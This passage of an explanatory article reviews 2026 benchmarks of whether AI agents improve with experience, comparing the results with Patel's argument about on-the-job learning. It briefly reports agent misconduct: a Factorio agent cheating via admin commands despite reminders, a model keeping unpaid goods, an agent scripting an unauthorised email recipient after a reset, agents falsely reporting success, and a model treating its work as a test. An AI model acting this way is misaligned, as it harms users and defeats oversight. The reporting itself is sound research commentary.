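The experienced agent may be faster because it still has a program from earlier work. To remove this head start, Qin and colleagues timed each agent from its first working solution. They also ran an experiment in which every task began with a fresh session and no old files. In some runs, the agent received only short cards it had written about earlier experiments, with the evidence for each claim and the conditions under which the claim might fail. In other runs, it received cards from an unrelated series of tasks, or no cards.

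If an agent does better with its own lesson cards than with unrelated ones, the content of the lessons must be helping. If unrelated cards help just as much, the benefit probably comes from general advice, such as checking the data before building anything. In testing, relevant cards changed how agents worked but didn't reliably improve their final results.

An employer may not care about the difference, because a bookkeeper who reuses last year's spreadsheet is doing her job well. But it matters for Patel's argument about skills that improve with practice, because an old file is little use when the next task requires a new judgement.

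### What these tests leave out

Few of these tests include people. Specialists reviewed the tasks in Continual Learning Bench, but Asawa and colleagues report no scores for human learners. Li and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 college students per game and paid extra for the highest scores. Their main comparison uses the best one, three or five players in each game, chosen after the results were in, which favours lucky people as well as fast learners. The best player beats every agent but the average player loses to nearly all of them, so the choice of players determines whether people or agents come out ahead. An employer chooses a worker before seeing the results, so the fairest comparison is probably with someone between the best and the average player.

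The tests are also short. Qin and colleagues use three to five tasks in a series, and the longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 hands of poker. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that people may want agents to work for much longer, but longer tests cost more and are harder to check. They haven't yet tested agents that update their weights, so their results are little evidence for or against that reply to Patel.

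These tests usually give much clearer feedback than an office does. A database answer is right or wrong, and the games return a score. The survival task is closer to real work because the agent never learns its score and has to notice for itself when a new study conflicts with its earlier conclusions. None of the tests includes vague feedback from a boss, such as a remark that a cut "drags a bit" with no further explanation.

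Tacit skill is the hardest thing to include in a test. If a program can generate a hidden rule and score the answers, someone has already written the rule down, so an agent could in principle put it in a note. Such tests can show that agents fail to learn what text can express, but they can't test Patel's third premise, that text isn't enough for everything else. Testing that premise requires a real person's judgement. The chess test by Yen and colleagues uses it, but the model only reads old games and gets no chance to practise.

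### A trial for the six-month editor

A direct test of Patel's example would need several podcasts, because one producer's taste may be unusually easy or hard to learn. Each show would take on two new human editors and an agent that keeps its experience by whatever method its developer prefers. A reset copy of the agent would do the same work. The editors and both copies of the agent would start with the same instructions and archive of footage, finished episodes and edit history.

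The editors and the agent would all edit the same interviews each week for six months. The producer would respond as producers normally do, with a rewritten opening, a vague complaint or nothing. Halfway through, the show's format would change, perhaps from long conversations to short explanations. A few later episodes would return to the old format to test whether the editors and the agent still remembered how to make it.

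At the start and end, everyone would also cut a set of interviews they had not seen before. The producer would judge all these cuts at the end, in pairs and in random order, without knowing who made them or when. If the producer instead scored the early cuts in January and the late ones in July, a change in their standards could look like learning. The trial would need roughly 100 comparisons to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often the agent's cut beats a human editor's. If each clip lasted a minute, that would take the producer a little over three hours.

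The agent's improvement could then be compared with a person's:

share of human learning = (agent with experience − reset copy) / (editors at the end − editors at the start)

Based on the producer's choices, the new editors might score 5 out of 10 at the start and 8 at the end. If the agent with experience scores 6 and its reset copy scores 5, the agent has learned a third as much as the editors. The reset copy's score matters just as much, because Amodei expects a model to learn most of the job from the archive without needing the six months.

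| Result after six months | Whose view it would support |
|---|---|
| The editors improve a lot, while the agent does no better than its reset copy | Patel's |
| The agent with experience comes close to the editors, and its reset copy does not | People who think notes, long contexts or weight updates are enough |
| The reset copy already matches the editors | Amodei's |
| Neither agent can make a good cut, even with exact instructions | Greenblatt's, because something other than learning is holding them back |

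The last result requires a separate check, in which someone tells the agents exactly where to cut. If they still fail, the problem is probably how they use the editing software.

A final comparison would show what the agent's improvement consists of. Fresh copies of the agent would edit the same interviews, some with only the agent's notes, some with only its saved examples, and some with only notes from another show. If the copies with the agent's own notes did as well as the experienced agent, Patel would be wrong that such a skill can't be written down. If the agent had improved but none of the copies could match it, some of the improvement would have to be stored elsewhere, such as in its full history or its updated weights.

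The trial would have to use one model throughout, apart from any training on the job itself, or gains from a new release could be mistaken for learning. But much better models may come out during the six months, so the producer should also judge cuts that the newest model makes using the archive and the experienced agent's notes. If that model beat both the experienced agent and the editors, a podcast might do better to wait for new releases than to train an agent on the job.

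## What tests of repeated work have found

The tests researchers ran in 2026 are much smaller than a six-month trial with podcast editors. Most give an agent three to 120 related tasks and check whether its experience helps. They also keep the model's weights frozen, so they test only long contexts and written memory.

### Where experience helped

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory on Continual Learning Bench. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, averaged 25.4% of the possible improvement over its reset copy, but the share varied widely across the six tasks. The table shows the share on each task for five of the systems, calculated from the paper's totals. The notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it works. A negative figure means the agent did worse with experience than without it.

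| Task | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 71% | 75% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| Answering questions about a database | 25% | 11% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Mapping radio channels | 24% | 23% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | 23% | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Predicting patients' survival | 7% | 16% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
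| Playing poker | 3% | −25% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% | 20.1% | 20.2% | 8.6% |

The largest gains came from the sales task, in which an agent forecasts demand for a company with three shops. Each year it receives one shop's sales for the past year, and the company's system discards older data. An agent that keeps its files can build up several years of records from all three shops, while its reset copy has only one year from one shop. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast, Sonnet averaged 0.43 when reset and 0.83 with its full history. But a real company would keep its sales records and give them to any new analyst. Without this task, Sonnet's average gain falls from 25.4% to about 16%.

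Good record-keeping also helps in the radio task. The agent sees 90 scans of a band, one at a time, and after each scan it has to list every channel in use, including those whose transmitters are silent at the time. GPT-5.4's reports overlapped with the correct answer by 22% when it was reset and by 51% with its full history. This improvement mainly required remembering which channels it had already seen.

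Agents gained much less when they had to draw a conclusion from many cases. In the survival task, they receive 20 datasets of patient records from five fictional studies. Each study measures different things, uses its own codes and recruits an unrepresentative group of patients, so agents have to combine what the studies show. Seven of the 12 systems did worse than their reset copies. In one run, the agent had notes on the variables in earlier studies when it reached its fifteenth dataset, which lacked the variables that define 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent decided that those definitions "don't apply here" and gave all 28 groups the same survival figures, although its notes could have helped it tell them apart. Yen and colleagues found a similar weakness when models had to learn a pattern from many examples in a long context.

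Four of the 12 systems also did worse with experience at fixing bugs in two open-source projects. Amodei's argument about programming may explain this. The agent can read the code each time, so forgetting the previous bug harms its work less than losing last year's sales figures would harm an analyst's.

Claude Opus 4.7 costs more than Sonnet 4.6 but gained less in this test, improving by 19.5% with its full history. The test included no models newer than April 2026, and later ones may do better. In July, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history was still first on Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard, with a gain of 24.1%.

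### A head start that fades

An agent can use experience to work faster, to produce better work, or both. Qin and colleagues separated the two effects by testing five agents on their series of half-hour machine-learning problems. In some problems, the agents had to forecast electricity use or traffic. In others, they had to find an equation that fits noisy data or a way to sort records into categories.

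The table shows the experienced agent's lead over its reset copy on a 100-point scale, comparing each one's best solution so far. The last column gives the average time each took to produce its first working solution.

| Agent | After a quarter of the time | Halfway | After three quarters | At the deadline | First working solution, experienced and reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +44.6 | +26.1 | +13.2 | +1.7 | 9.5 and 18.7 minutes |
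| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +26.7 | +21.3 | +24.6 | +6.9 | 7.7 and 16.3 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | +18.9 | +1.6 | −6.2 | −0.5 | 8.4 and 9.2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | +18.3 | +19.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 | 7.7 and 11.1 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +11.4 | +9.5 | +3.5 | −1.2 | 6.1 and 8.5 minutes |
| Average | +24.0 | +15.7 | +6.5 | +1.2 | |

After a quarter of the time, or seven and a half minutes, many reset copies had not submitted anything, and an agent without a working solution scores zero. The early lead of 24 points therefore mostly reflects which agents had submitted something. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at each agent's first working solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a clear advantage, of 6.6 points. When they also subtracted the quality of that first solution, none of the five agents did better with experience. Experience helped the agents reach a first working solution sooner, and sometimes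 a better one, but it didn't make them better at improving that solution afterwards.

Sonnet 4.6 was also the only agent whose final choice of solution was much better on average, by 7.6 points. Most of that gain came from two of the nine groups of problems, finding equations (+41.2) and forecasting for energy systems (+18.5). Its average gain on the other seven was about 1.2 points. In most cases the researchers ran each pair of agents only once, so one good or bad run could change these figures a lot.

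In one run, Sonnet noticed that the data in a new forecasting problem had the same structure as in the previous one, so it reused its program and refitted it to the new numbers. Its first solution was better than the one its reset copy finished with. An employer would welcome that, but saving a useful tool is different from developing the kind of judgement that Patel sees in his editors.

The stronger models had less room to improve. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 80 without earlier experience, compared with 70 for Sonnet 4.6, and the two models' final results were slightly worse with experience. This fits the idea that high first-day performance can make up for slow learning. But the scale has a maximum score, and a problem that an agent can nearly finish in half an hour leaves little room to benefit from skill that takes months to acquire.

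In a separate experiment on one group of problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage from experience shrank as the time limit rose from 15 minutes to an hour, except in the quality of its first attempt. A reset agent can use the extra time to rediscover what the experienced agent had already learned. Experience is therefore most useful when work is urgent or computing time is expensive.

Some results suggest that useful experience accumulates. On the artificial problems, which the researchers built with a shared structure, four of the five agents had a larger lead on every later problem than on the first. On a weather forecasting problem, however, more preparation didn't steadily help GPT-5.4. Its first solution was better than a fresh copy's by 3.6 points after two earlier problems, 5.5 after four and 5.3 after six, but its final solution was slightly worse in all three cases. Each of these figures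 comes from a single run.

### Agents and students in unfamiliar games

The two tests above compare an agent only with itself. Li and colleagues also compared agents with people on their 20 games with invented rules. The five hardest games count three times as much as the others in the averages. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which for most games is the highest possible score.

"Best student" in the table means the student with the highest peak score among the 21 to 30 who played each game, so the row can combine up to 20 different people. A player's peak is their highest score in any round, and a round is one play of the game. For agents, the peak is averaged over three independent trials. The slope is in points per round.

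| Player | Peak | Average score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |

The best students peaked slightly higher than the best agents and improved faster, but they scored lower on average because the agents played well more consistently. The comparison also favours the best students because they were picked after the fact, while averaging three trials removes much of the luck from an agent's score.

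The average student improved by about half as many points per round as Opus 5.5. This is some evidence against the view that people learn much better than models from a few attempts. It is not decisive against Patel, because an employee has more time and motivation than a student in an experiment. In one game, players had to work out the rules of a machine by testing it. One of the two best students ran 40 tests in the first round and none in the last, and the other stopped testing after two rounds. Some agents wrote programs to solve this problem, but the students weren't allowed to use code or AI tools.

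Li and colleagues compared the top three students in each game with six versions of Opus 5, in the games that stay the same from round to round. The students changed their actions more between rounds, with a similarity from one round to the next of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the agents. After a worse round, the students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time and the agents 22%. People may be more willing to abandon a strategy that works fairly well. However, the students' 33% is only 13 cases out of 39, and the difference in recovery could easily have arisen by chance.

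Opus 5 also scored higher in the games when it had a record of earlier rounds. With a simple harness that discarded everything between rounds, it averaged 36.6, and its scores tended to fall slightly. When the same harness put the full record of earlier rounds into its context, it averaged 48.2 and gained 2.9 points per round. Agents can therefore learn rules that they could not have known from training.

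Many agents can also apply the rules they learn in a new situation. In the game about a king's tastes, Opus 5 compared the dishes he had accepted and refused, worked out a condition with five features, and used it to choose correctly from menus it had never seen. GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu throughout three of its rounds, though the king had refused some of the dishes in that position. The researchers also ran the ten games with changing details in a version where nothing changed. Opus 5's slope in OpenCode was 4.1 in that version and 3.5 when the details changed. Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2, which suggests that much of what it learned applied only to the version it had played.

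Some failures had little to do with learning. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 correctly listed which guests could not stay in which rooms, but it filled the rooms without planning ahead and so had no safe room left for the last guest. Greenblatt would see this as support for his view that weaknesses other than poor learning often hold agents back first. But the agent did learn something from the mistake, because in the next round it reserved rooms for the most difficult guests.

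### Practice at a longer game

Agents did much worse when they were given the rules of a game and asked to become good at it. Epoch AI has models play part of the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times. The models get the rulebook, a card database and a map, and Epoch encourages them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. It tells them to aim for the highest score in the last fifth of their games, so they are free to experiment before that. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 games. All three stayed far below the score of an expert human, who got 20 out of 21 points.

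One game takes a person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of plays, so the expert's score shows how well a person can eventually play, not how fast a beginner would improve. Still, 30 games would take a person 60 to 120 hours, and a beginner who made no progress in that time would be unusual.

This result is the closest to Patel's complaint. In the invented games, a player improves a great deal by discovering a few hidden facts, such as what the king dislikes. In Earthborne Rangers, the facts are in the rulebook, and a player improves by making better decisions over a long game, where it is harder to tell which decision caused a poor result. The agents may be good at finding out how something works but poor at improving at it through practice.

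Memory limits could also explain part of the failure. In Epoch AI's standard set-up, the harness compacts most models' contexts at 250,000 tokens, so an agent may lose details of earlier games unless it wrote them down. The published learning results cover only a few models. Since September, Epoch has analysed its learning experiments internally instead of publishing the charts, so newer models may have started to improve with practice without this appearing in the public charts.

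### Five assignments in the same job

The tests so far are either narrow or artificial. *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. It has 120 series of five assignments, written by more than 50 specialists in fields such as law, finance, healthcare and engineering. Each assignment builds on the earlier ones, and the agent keeps its memory from one series to the next. In one series, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It has to list the bugs that later versions fixed, find out whether one of them makes a counter unreliable, adapt the fixes to the team's version, show that the result is secure, and write a notice for customers.

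With one chance to revise each failed assignment, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five assignments in a series in 28 of the 120 series. The feedback it received before revising named the type of problem but not the exact mistake. With one attempt and no feedback, it passed 42.2% of the assignments.

The grading is strict. An agent that fails an assignment can't continue, and the rest of the series counts as failed. To pass, it has to meet every item on a list that averages 27. A model does the grading, and it agreed with human graders on about 97% of items. With so many items per assignment, even occasional grading errors could cause correct work to fail.

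These scores can't show how much the agents learned, because the exam has no reset copy to compare them with. The paper describes such a comparison as a separate experiment. The pass rates at each stage can't show it either. With a chance to revise, Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. In the series it was still working on, it then passed 66% of the second assignments, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. Experience might explain why it held up well as the work continued, but the series it found hardest had already dropped out, so the later figures come from series that suited it better.

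The effect of feedback is similarly hard to interpret. A chance to revise raised the median system's pass rate by 5.3 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 13.2. These gains don't require an agent to remember the correction a week later, because a second attempt lets it correct one piece of work, and passing unlocks further assignments.

The exam does show that scores depend heavily on the harness. Six models averaged 28.2% in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in one called OpenClaw, when both allowed a revision. A company that tries an agent in a poor harness could easily conclude that the model can't do the job. But harnesses differ in more than memory, so the gap doesn't measure how well either one helps a model learn.

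### When experience makes an agent worse

A reset copy has one advantage over an experienced agent because it can't carry over a bad lesson. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds over 120 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), while its reset copy won 317. With its full history in context, the same model won 340, so the notes, rather than the experience itself, seem to have hurt its play. Asawa and colleagues don't analyse the notes in detail. The opponents change during the series, so the model may have kept applying advice about one opponent to another.

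Agents can also react too strongly to recent feedback. In the sales task, an agent concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a bed in New York, and it changed its forecast to show almost no growth for five years. After the next result, it concluded that it had predicted too few and forecast growth of about 16% a year. It treated each new result as a reason to abandon its previous estimate of long-term demand. Its overall score fell only from 0.945 to 0.936, but a shop that ordered stock based on those forecasts would have struggled.

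Even a sensible lesson can harm an agent that applies it too widely. Opus 5 once started a long series of experiments before saving any solution and ran out of time with nothing to submit. It then wrote itself a rule to save a working solution within about three minutes. On a later problem it followed the rule but explored very little. It made two valid submissions and scored 0.978, where 1 is perfect, while its reset copy made eight and scored 0.998. Other work on the same machine may have slowed the experienced agent, so the rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

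A person who had missed one deadline might also become too cautious, but a good manager would notice and tell her that she now had time to try more ideas. The agent's rule stays in force until the agent or someone else revises it. Qin and colleagues also cite AgentCL, a test with controlled series of tasks in coding, research and reasoning, to support the point that keeping experience doesn't always help.

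### Full histories and written lessons

Asawa and colleagues conclude that a model with its full history in context learns better than one with a dedicated memory system. Their results support this for some systems. With GPT-5.4, the average gain was 20.1% using the full history, compared with 8.6% using ACE's playbook and 7.8% using a notepad. A complete run with ACE also cost $62.80, more than three times as much as one with the full history.

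Mem0, which stores short facts and searches for relevant ones, doesn't fit this conclusion. With the same model, it gained 20.2% and cost almost the same as the full history. Its absolute scores were somewhat lower because its reset copy started out weaker. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained 9.4% and the full history 6.2%, though that difference is within the margin of error.

Mem0 and the full history reached the same average by succeeding at different tasks. Mem0 did better on the database questions and the bug fixes, where an agent often needs one particular fact, such as the name of a column or the location of a file. The full history did better on sales forecasts and radio channels, which require combining many observations. Mem0 retrieved only ten memories at a time, so it could easily have missed some of the relevant ones. ACE gained nothing on the radio task. Its playbook is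 designed for general lessons, and the agent probably needed a plain list of frequencies.

Results on the invented games were equally mixed. Li and colleagues gave Kimi K3 and Opus 5 the same games with six kinds of memory. These included the full history; Reflexion's written self-criticism; EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions and a small helper program after each round; ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons from successes and failures; and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures only from successful rounds.

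| Memory | Kimi K3, peak | Kimi K3, slope | Opus 5, peak | Opus 5, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 63.3 | 4.69 | 60.9 | 2.87 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 1.01 | 66.1 | 2.52 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 3.35 | 64.8 | 2.93 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 2.59 | 60.2 | 2.85 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 0.62 | 50.7 | 0.43 |
| None | 54.7 | 0.42 | 53.4 | −1.08 |

The full history had the highest peak and the steepest slope with Kimi K3, but came first on none of the study's four measures with Opus 5. Opus 5 may write better lessons than Kimi K3, in which case written memory should become more competitive as models improve. Two models are too few to establish that trend, and the much weaker GPT-5 Mini doesn't fit it, since Reflexion had a higher peak than the full history with that model.

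Li and colleagues suggest that full histories help because the agent can go back to the original evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. In a game about making gems, an agent using EvoTest tried a combination of better gems, which failed. Its instructions then ruled out combining any gems of that quality or higher, although it had tested only one pair. The agent scored the same in each of its last three rounds. But keeping the evidence doesn't guarantee that an agent will look at it again. Opus 5 in OpenCode could still look back at earlier rounds, yet it made a very similar mistake after a failed combination and kept repeating a plan that earned 426 of a possible 791 points.

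The harness made a bigger difference than the form of memory. Opus 5 peaked at 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code, compared with 66.1 for the best of the six kinds of memory. In OpenCode, the model can decide when to review earlier results, run a calculation or check a plan. With Kimi K3, OpenCode also used 56% fewer input tokens than putting the full history into every request. Much of this advantage may come from better tools rather than better memory, but the results suggest that an agent benefits from being able to consult its records when needed.

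Qin and colleagues tested written lessons more directly, by giving agents lesson cards. On a series of energy forecasting problems, cards from the same series improved Sonnet 4.6's final results by 14.7 points over no cards, and cards from an unrelated series improved them by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. The subject of the cards hardly mattered, so most of the benefit probably came from general good practice.

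Relevant cards could even lead to a worse result. On one problem, Sonnet's cards described what looked like the same dataset and recommended a particular kind of model. Sonnet followed the recommendation and had a working solution after nine minutes. With unrelated cards it needed 21 minutes, but it tried more approaches and ended with an error about 8% lower. With no cards, its error was slightly lower still.

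The tests in all of these comparisons are short enough for most or all of the record to fit in the context window, which favours full histories. At Nesov's rate, the largest current windows hold only six or seven weeks of work, so an agent in a longer job can't keep everything in context. Li and colleagues propose linking each written lesson to the events behind it, so that the agent can check the evidence when the lesson seems not to fit. The agent could then open the director's remark about donor letters from the note that summarises it.

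## How agents stall or get worse over long runs

Most of the tests so far give an agent a new task with clean inputs. An employee also has to work with what she made earlier, and a spreadsheet she sets up badly in January may still cause her problems in June. An agent that works continuously is in the same position, and its work can go wrong in three ways.

An agent may fail to improve, as when models played 30 games of Earthborne Rangers without getting better. In the notation used for Patel's argument, its gain g(t) then stays near zero. It may also repeat a mistake after receiving evidence that it was one, which an average score can hide if the agent is improving at other things. Or it may get worse, so that g(t) is negative and the employer would do better to start a fresh copy.

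The objection predicts that agents will fail to improve and will repeat mistakes, but not that they will get worse. Because the model's weights are frozen, any decline must come from the agent's context, its notes, its tools or the state in which it left the work.

### Code that an agent keeps extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents build on their own programs. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then has to add support for two more programming languages, search by the structure of the code, make automatic corrections, and finally support three more languages. The agent sees only the current requirements. If it scatters assumptions about Python through the first version, it has to rewrite a lot of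 code later.

Every checkpoint starts a new conversation and only the files carry over, so the decline can come from bad code written at an earlier checkpoint but not from a long context.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Each checkpoint's tests include those from earlier checkpoints, so one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints. The core tests cover behaviour the requirements spell out. Across all models, the share of checkpoints that passed them fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Later checkpoints may also be inherently harder, so problems in the earlier code may not explain the whole drop.

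Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code directly. Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through a function, and every added condition raises it. They give each function a mass,

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

and define erosion as the share of a program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten with a CC of 4 and 25 lines. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If the agent adds a feature by putting 44 more lines and ten more conditions into the large function, its mass becomes 30 × 12 = 360, and erosion rises to 360/560, or 64%.

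Erosion rose in 77% of runs. In one of them, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines, partly because the model repeated almost the same code for each of seven options.

Human programmers let code deteriorate too, but less. In 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. Many of these projects are mature, and a typical change to one may be smaller than a whole new feature, so it is harder to compare how fast the code erodes than how eroded it is.

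Instructions made the code cleaner overall but did little to stop it from getting worse over the run. When the prompt listed kinds of bad code to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Of the three models that got this prompt, only GPT-5.4 wrote code that improved from start to finish. The models can evidently write cleaner code when prompted. They probably don't do so by default because developers mostly train them to pass the current tests, which does little to reward preparing for later requirements.

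### The same task inside a longer job

To find out whether a job's length itself hurts performance, researchers can give agents the same task alone and as part of a longer job. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) does this with 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. The best model completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a better one, and no system finished a project.

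Independent errors could explain why no agent finished a project. A project has 195 scoring criteria on average, and an agent with a 99% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only 14% of the time (0.99¹⁹⁵). But independent errors would not explain why agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a project than on the same subtasks given separately and scored by the same criteria. Some of that gap may come from wrong figures carried over from an earlier step, which would cause trouble for a person too.

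Voss's *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026) describes a study of the same problem, *No Reset* (2026), by Romain Froger and co-authors. They strung together tasks from two established tests, GAIA2 for assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for programming, and let the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable. Training agents by RL on whole sequences instead of separate tasks made them more reliable in continuous work, and the improvement extended to other types of task without further training. Voss gives no figures for the drop or the improvement, so it is unclear how much of the loss the training reversed.

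*CRONOS* (2026) tested a similar method on robot-control models, which had to do four tasks in a row without anyone tidying up in between. Models trained without frequent resets did about as well as conventionally trained ones on the first task and better on later tasks. On the second task, one model succeeded 40% of the time instead of 26%, and another 33% instead of 18%. By the fourth task, the training had nearly doubled one model's success rate and tripled the other's.

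Conventional training starts each task afresh, so a model gets little practice in handling problems caused by its own earlier work. Training on sequences of tasks changes the weights, but the developer can do it once, before release. It is therefore evidence for Ryan Greenblatt's view that better training can fix much of what looks like a failure to learn on the job.

### A year with a vending machine

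Early attempts to let agents run a business went badly. Futurism describes an agent that ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, starting with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. In another experiment, Claude tried to call the FBI about a $2 daily charge.

Andon Labs, the company behind several of these experiments, now tests models in a simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and pay daily fees, and some suppliers try to cheat it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a run spans many millions of tokens, which is more than any current context window can hold.

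The best models no longer break down over long runs of Vending-Bench. Starting with $500, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol made some of its money by keeping goods it hadn't paid for. The benchmark's designers estimate that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

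Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5's $11,182. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came 12th in November. All year it treated its situation as a possible test, responding to a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and to customer complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It was in fact being tested, but responding this way may have made it too cautious to run the business well.

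The final balance is weak evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra learned, because an agent that made a steady $41 a day throughout would finish with about as much. To detect improvement, researchers would have to give a reset copy the same machine, stock and bank account late in the year and compare the two.

### A week of Factorio

In the computer game Factorio, a player builds an automated factory and uses its products to research new technologies. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 played for seven days with the help of copies of itself. Sonnet 5 completed 24 of 196 technologies and showed no signs of stalling. This is a good result for endurance, but it doesn't show learning, because a factory can keep supplying research while the player's skill stays the same.

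The model was bad at handling actions it couldn't undo. At one point it reset the game world, and its count of technologies fell from five to one, though it then recovered and carried on. More worryingly, in a different run the agent discovered administrator commands that put resources straight into its machines. It used them despite a recurring reminder not to cheat, and saved the trick as a reusable skill. The agent had learned something lasting from experience, but it was a behavior an employer wouldn't want.

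### Errors that lead to more errors

A language model produces text that fits what came before, so a record full of mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Sinha and colleagues that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors.

Errors also accumulate in the work itself. In *VETR* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna wrote programs that changed a three-dimensional scene to match a target, with up to ten tries. The error was 51.2% higher when each program ran on the scene left by the previous program than when each ran on the original scene. On tasks about an object's shape, the error was more than twice as high. In one of these tasks, the model kept stretching an already stretched object until it went out of view.

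Agents can also become idle during long runs. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports on coding agents that researchers left to do whatever they liked for tens of hours. After a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into repetitive loops, even though the harness compacted their contexts. Hourly resets helped, with a five-minute warning before each one so the agents could update their notes. These agents had no set job, so something like boredom may be less of a problem for agents with assigned work.

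In both experiments, agents did better when given a fresh start with the same weights. Such failures can therefore be fixed without changing the weights. Changing them could even make the failures harder to fix, because if an agent trained on a record full of its own mistakes, a reset would no longer remove them.

But a reset also throws away good work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analyses and reset the working environment once, partway through. Resets helped where the continuous run had been going badly and hurt where it had been going well. Chance probably accounts for part of this, because a task chosen for having gone badly will usually go better on another try. Still, an agent needs to judge whether its work is worth keeping, and better training can help with that. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that RL made a model better at checking what it had written and at recovering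 from failed commands, though recovery remained its weakest skill.

### Decisions that lose their reasons

Agents can also get worse when a compaction summary keeps a decision or its result but drops the reason, and the agent later reverses the decision or applies it where it doesn't belong. Patel's complaint that Claude Code undid an optimisation after compaction is an example.

The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes a case from OpenAI's reports on its own agents. In October 2026, after a reset mid-task, an agent turned to an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts that would have added an unauthorised recipient to a message, but it never ran them. Zava recommends that the harness reload the task and the agent's permissions after every reset or compaction, before the agent can use a tool again.

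That remedy requires no change to the weights, and neither does Mowshowitz's suggestion of recording the reason for an optimisation in a code comment.

### Habits that outlast the facts

An agent can also keep acting on a belief that is no longer true. Xu and colleagues had six models, mostly lightweight ones, use a calendar, a task list and an email program, then changed one detail without notice. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent's tool description listed the new name, but an agent that had scheduled an event before often wrote "attendees" anyway. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with nobody invited. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

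Some of the changes affected only what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain this, the agents' success depended on their experience:

| Earlier experience | Success on the final task |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| With the current version | 100% |
| With the old version | 23% |

When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. At most 6% of experienced agents looked anything up before acting. With complete documentation, they failed 348 times and reported success in 347 of those cases.

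This is almost the opposite of Patel's complaint, because the agents learned from a single success and then relied on it too much. Training the habit into the weights would probably only make it harder to remove. Telling the agents that the software had changed barely helped. Reading back the stored event after each change did help, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model. Another result suggests a remedy that needs fewer calls. When the earlier example included a step that checked the outcome, agents copied that step too and avoided most of the failures.

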